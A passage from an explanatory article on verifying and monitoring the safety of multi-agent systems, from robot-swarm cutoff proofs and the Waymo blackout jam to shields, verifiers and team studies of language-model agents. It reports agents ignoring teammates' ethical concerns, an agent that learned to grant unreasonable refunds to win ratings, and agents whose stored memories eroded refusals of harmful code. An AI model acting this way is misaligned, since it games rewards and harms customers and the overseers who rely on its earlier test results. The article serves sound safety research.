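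A safety guarantee covers only the harms that someone thought to specify. A "no collisions" requirement, for example, does not rule out robots blocking each other forever. A proof can reveal a dangerous pattern only if the model includes the conditions that produce it.

### Proofs for swarms of any size

One of those conditions is the number of agents. A pattern may appear only in large teams, so a proof for ten robots does not necessarily cover eleven. A cutoff is a team size $c$ for which checking any formula of a certain kind gives the same result as it would for every larger team. An engineer who has checked such a formula for the sizes up to $c$ has therefore covered all sizes.

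Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, applied this idea to the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep robots together using short-range radio. Their robots move on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. All robots start in the same cell, choose a direction and move one cell per step. A robot is in contact if another robot is within one cell. (The paper sets the contact threshold to 2, but its example works only if this number includes the robot itself.) The rules are:

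- A robot in forward mode goes straight on while it has contact. If it loses contact, it turns round and switches to coherence mode.
- A robot in coherence mode goes straight on until it regains contact. Then it turns left or right at random and switches back to forward mode.

The requirement is that every robot keeps regaining contact, however long the swarm runs. With three robots, it can fail as follows:

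1. Two robots go right, to column 2. The third goes left and comes out in column 5. The shortest way between them is through column 1, so they are two cells apart and out of range.
2. The pair have contact with each other and keep going right. The third robot has lost contact, so it turns round and goes right as well.
3. All three now move in the same direction at the same speed. The distance stays at two cells, and the third robot never regains contact.

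The same failure is possible in every larger swarm, because all the extra robots can go right with the pair.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program works without anyone having to spot this. It builds a model that follows a few robots exactly and records only which states the others occupy, not how many are in each. This makes the model finite, although it represents swarms of every size. If the formula holds in this model, it holds for every swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model also allows some runs that no real swarm could produce. The program then looks for a team size at which real robots can reproduce everything the model allows and extra robots would not interfere.

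For the alpha algorithm, finding a cutoff of 3 took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. The requirement holds for two robots but fails for three, and because of the cutoff, it also fails for every larger swarm. Without a cutoff, engineers would have to check each swarm size separately, and the check for seven robots ran out of time.

A cutoff does not always exist, and the search for one may never end. The method also assumes identical robots. In this example, any number of them can share a cell, whereas on a real floor with 25 cells, a thirtieth robot could not simply follow the others. The example therefore leaves out crowding, which causes many harmful patterns in large teams.

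In their work on emergent properties, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure that always terminates. For a given formula, it finds a team size above which either the formula or its negation always holds. They applied it to another gathering rule, the beta algorithm, to ask whether all the robots eventually form one permanent cluster, and obtained a size of 16. They state that a model checker would find that the property fails at that size, but they do not report running the check. It would involve more than twice as many robots as the alpha algorithm check that ran out of time. Both methods determine whether a named property holds in large swarms, but they do not discover patterns that nobody has named.

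### Looking for patterns in simulation

A simulation can reveal a pattern that no one has defined, if something in the results looks wrong. Altmann and colleagues trained two agents separately and then ran them together in small grid worlds. Each agent observed its own position and its nearest target, but not the other agent. In one world, both had to pass through the same door from opposite sides. They reached it at the same moment and blocked each other until the episode ended after 30 steps. An engineer could notice that neither agent reached its target, even without a formula for blocking.

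In the other world, the agents had to collect coins. In 15 of 20 random layouts, both went for the same coin, and the slower agent then trailed the faster one from coin to coin without collecting any. This problem is easier to overlook than the blocked door, because the team still finishes the task, only more slowly.

Small changes to what the agents observed fixed both problems. At the door, for example, one agent received an extra target that sent it on a short detour, and the pair then finished in 13 steps on average. But only six of the ten training runs for this task converged. The researchers had also designed both worlds to produce these patterns, so the study doesn't show how often a search would find unexpected ones.

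*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) comes closer to a real search. A swarm violated a requirement about fire exits in simple simulations, detailed simulations and physical tests. In the simulations, robots also spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their main tasks. The engineers recognised this as a possible livelock, in which robots keep moving without making progress.

### Driverless taxis in a blackout

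On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If a car is uncertain, it may request confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and it waits for the answer. This rule is sensible for one car, because the answer usually comes quickly and waiting is safer than guessing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, when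 the fleet was smaller.

A queue shows why fleet size matters. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. If the fleet sends eight a minute, no car waits long, but if it sends twelve, the backlog grows by two cars a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last will wait six minutes. Cars that wait in the road also hold up other traffic. Stanford CIS noted that some of the taxis were blocking each other, and that this is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

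Waymo (2026) reported to California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

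The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. It also writes that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads.

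Waymo does not name learning as a cause in either of its accounts. People chose the rule that a car should wait for an answer and decided how many remote workers to employ. Learned software may have affected how often the cars were unsure, but Waymo does not discuss this. The jam was still emergent, because a single car with the same software would have received a prompt answer.

An engineer could have written a suitable team requirement in advance, such as "no car blocks an intersection for more than two minutes". But a proof or simulation would have exposed the problem only if it included a citywide blackout, hundreds of cars and a limited number of remote workers.

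### Monitoring the whole fleet

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Each request looks normal on its own, so the problem shows only in the total. In the queue example, an alert set at nine requests a minute would go off before any backlog formed. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often.

An alert of this kind works only for the statistic that someone chose to monitor. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026. A count of requests about dark traffic lights would probably have given no warning of this.

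Even the right statistic can be hard to interpret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an audit of pricing programs. The audit can miss inflated prices when the auditor does not know the sellers' costs, because the same prices would be competitive if costs were higher.

The operator also needs a safe way to respond. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Stopping every car where it was would have made the jam worse.

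## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can search files, run code or issue a refund as well as write. Companies run such agents in teams, typically with a manager agent that divides up a task and others that carry out the parts. Most of the methods covered so far come from work on robots and vehicles. Some also apply to these teams, but only for the parts of the work that an engineer can describe exactly.

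### Text instead of movement

Each robot at the warehouse crossing has only two possible actions, but a language-model agent acts by producing text, either a message to a teammate or a call to a tool. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different messages of 100 tokens, so nobody can go through a team's joint actions and mark the safe ones.

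Even a single message is hard to classify. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, note that an ordinary web service returns data in a fixed format, while an agent receives free text that its model interprets and may act on. The message "Deal with this one as usual" might have no effect on one agent and make another pay out money, depending on what each has read before.

Language-model agents also work in environments that have no small model. The shield for the warehouse aisle needed 27 states, but there is no comparable list of states for a company's files, mailboxes and customers. An engineer can still model parts of such an environment, such as whether a customer has confirmed an order.

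These agents can also change without anyone retraining them. They write notes and read them later, share notes with teammates, and build new tools. Some also train further on their own output. An engineer can treat the notes as part of the state, so that the policy stays fixed. But a test with empty notes then covers only a tiny part of the state space, and the agent leaves that part as soon as it starts work.

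### Rules a shield can enforce

Suppose a team of agents handles refunds and must never pay more than £100 without a manager's approval. A small program can check every payment before it goes out, and it only has to store which refunds a manager has approved. If every route to the payment system passes through this check, the rule holds whatever the agents write, just as a robot shield works for any policy.

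A shield for a robot also has to look ahead, because a robot can get into a position where a crash is unavoidable. Software agents can usually stop without causing harm, so blocking the forbidden call is often enough. But if an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the shield then blocks the new booking, the customer is left without a flight, so the shield would have to look ahead in cases like this too.

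Checking each payment separately does not enforce a rule about totals. If the company allows £1,000 of refunds a day, twenty agents that each pay out £100 exceed the limit, even though each payment passes its own check. The agents need a shared counter, which amounts to a central shield. Unlike a central shield for robots, it needs little computation, because it tracks one number instead of every robot's position.

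*Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies checks of this kind, in which a program inspects an action and the current state before admitting or refusing the action. One such check tests whether a command names an installed program, has valid syntax and uses only options that the program supports. It is harder to check whether a well-formed command is also sensible. The paper measures how many admitted actions silently fail, and also how many are correct, because a check that refused everything would be safe but useless.

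Rules about meaning are harder still to enforce. To apply a rule such as "never reveal a customer's illness", the shield has to interpret text, and usually the only practical way to do that is with another language model. Because that model can make mistakes, the shield reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and consider monitoring during operation the most mature way to enforce safety rules. In one study of household agents, a monitor that had learned from recorded runs how violations develop reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. According to the review, the guarantees such monitors offer cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

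### Contracts and proofs

A contract needs enforceable promises. An instruction in an agent's prompt is not enough, because the model may not follow it. One of Zheng and Zhang's proposed security principles would make a better promise: an agent may pass on only permissions that it holds itself. If agents get permissions in no other way, a chain of delegation cannot add any. For example, if the first agent has no permission to delete customer records, no agent further down the chain has it either. Software can enforce this rule without interpreting the agents' messages.

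However, the promise does not prevent harmful combinations. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records and send messages outside the company. It could give one permission to each of two teammates, who could then leak the records together, as in the example used to illustrate Spera's theorem.

The review by Dantas and colleagues found no general method for using proofs about individual language-model agents to prove that a team is safe, however its members are connected. It lists contracts between agents as a direction for future research.

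Verification works best when the team follows a fixed workflow. The review describes AgentProof, a tool that turns a workflow into a graph and checks every path through it. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. But many agents choose their next step as they go, so there is no complete graph to check in advance. When agents work at the same time, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it does for robots.

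Someone also has to write the formula, and language models can help with this. But in one benchmark GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8%. A model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but proving the wrong formula gives false confidence, however good the verifier is.

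### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

The review's best-known result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which studied single agents rather than teams. A safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule.

The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and an online shop. The researchers ran 2,970 episodes with two small open models and three designs. In the simplest design, a model acted directly. In the most guarded design, the same model also served as a verifier, which had the company's rules and could reject an action and ask for another. An audit program then checked the episodes for violations, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity. The larger model reached the highest interception rate, 94%, in the shop.

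The table compares the simplest design with the most guarded one. "Safe" is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, and "unsafe" is the share in which it completed the task but broke one.

| Model and setting | Safe, no verifier | Safe, with verifier | Unsafe, no verifier | Unsafe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
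| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The share of safe successes (SSR) was never lower with the verifier than without it, so the data do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR". These models hardly ever completed a task safely, even when nothing blocked them. The largest improvement, from 0.7% to 4.7%, was a rise from one episode in 150 to seven. The experiment does show that rejecting an unsafe action doesn't enable a weak model to find a safe one. The verifier also made the agents process two to three times as much text.

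Replacing an unsafe action, as a robot's post-shield does, may work better than rejecting it. The review describes Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of nine main claims in the field. They give seven, including the one drawn from Sah and colleagues, the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They give none the highest rating. One person selected the studies for their review, and a later check found 11 relevant ones missing.

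### The same models alone and in teams

The most direct way to test whether safety carries over from single agents to teams is to give the same task to one agent and to a team running on the same model. Shen and colleagues did this for business tasks and found that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower for ethics than a single agent. Human raters who judged 74 of the consulting proposals confirmed the gap, giving teams an average score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The teams did better on the business side of the tasks. In the transcripts, when some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, a pattern that a single agent could not show.

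Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and for remedies. They tested each of five Claude models about 30 times in each set-up. The basic team had one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

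No program can do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases costs at least

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445 \text{ per patient}.$$

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. A program that treated everyone would score 100%, so a higher score reflects a more cautious trade-off, not necessarily a better program.

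Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test on one task is therefore a poor guide to how teams of the same model will do on another.

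Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the complete program or to fix a danger they had noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 3.9 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

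Another language model labelled the transcripts for this analysis, and it was given each run's final result beforehand. It had to support every label with a quotation, but a bad result may still have influenced its labels, which would exaggerate the effect. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Teams did best when the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system and one programmer was responsible for the system's safety, with authority to change any file. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, teams with both safety measures scored 31.8 points above ordinary teams and about 8 points above the single agent. A single agent that had also been told it was responsible for safety did about as well as these teams, so the improvement probably came more from the instructions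 than from teamwork. On the consulting tasks, adding an independent ethics lead to teams of Opus 4.1 also raised their ethics score above a single agent's.

Anthropic researchers took part in both studies, which mainly tested the company's own models, but other groups report similar results. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found that the same models carried out harmful tasks more often inside multi-agent systems than alone. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) found more unsafe behaviour in scenarios with several agents than with one in every set-up. Part of that difference may arise because more agents have more chances to do something unsafe.

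A fair comparison should also give both sides the same resources. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares teams of four agents with a single agent that gets four passes at the task. Its main experiment isolates the effect of messages by varying how they are delivered while keeping the tasks and models the same. The experiment has 960 matched blocks, from 48 pairs of tasks, four models and five repetitions. The comparison with the single agent is less controlled, because that agent has all the information and permissions that the team divides among its members.

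### Weak members and combined protocols

Teams often mix models because it is cheaper to give routine reading to a smaller model. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects safety in two commercial coding tools. They asked 180 questions about document collections containing false information and counted how often the tools adopted it.

In three of the tests, a strong model that read the documents itself was misled at most once in 180 questions. When it delegated the reading to a weaker model, it gave the false answer to 20, 44 and 75 questions. Delegating to an equally strong model led to at most one error, so delegation alone did not cause the errors.

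The paper concludes that the weakest agent determines the safety of the system. This is roughly right for the first two tests, where the weaker model alone was misled 22 and 58 times. In the third, it was misled 136 times alone, and the team did considerably better. The team also got some questions wrong that the weaker model had answered correctly alone. In other tests, the strong model alone was misled in most cases. The safest conclusion is that a strong manager does not make up for a weak reader. The manager's own test record applies only when it reads the documents itself, not when it delegates the reading.

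The software that connects agents can have similar problems. Agents exchange messages and call tools through shared rules called protocols. Zheng and Zhang's composition-safety principle requires each protocol's security properties to hold even when a shared component links it to other protocols. They built formal models of five combinations, and a model checker found violations that analyzing each protocol alone could not reveal. Some of the properties they checked are requirements they consider necessary but the protocols do not promise to meet. Even so, the result gives engineers a reason to verify the combination they run.

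### Agents that change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after agents updated themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. With an empty memory, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced harmful code for 0.6%. With the stored strategies, it refused 54.4%, produced harmful code for 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter. The stored strategies also made the prompt longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to this extra length rather than the strategies' content.

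The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour on ten test questions was stable for 50 rounds, and an operator testing it then would have found nothing wrong. By round 60, its behaviour had collapsed. In between, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun treating refunds as a way to get good ratings.

Tools that agents build for one task can create risks in the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, where the first was harmless and the second had a security risk. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In some cases the tool an agent had built for the first task was insecure, and in others the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

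In the experiment closest to a team of agents, an optimisation program rearranged a workflow (the way several model calls fit together) to improve its results on programming tasks. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts, then combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing about the design looks dangerous. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

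Simple countermeasures helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with countermeasure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | tell the agent that memories are only for reference |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | tell the combining step to consider safety |

Further training has a similar effect. Models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included changes in memory and tools in its risk tests.

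For an operator, a new entry in an agent's memory is like a policy update, even though no one has altered the model. A refund limit enforced by separate software still applies after the new entry, but the operator can no longer rely on earlier safe test runs. If the agents share notes, one agent's bad lesson can reach the whole team, so the operator would have to repeat the tests with the team's current notes.
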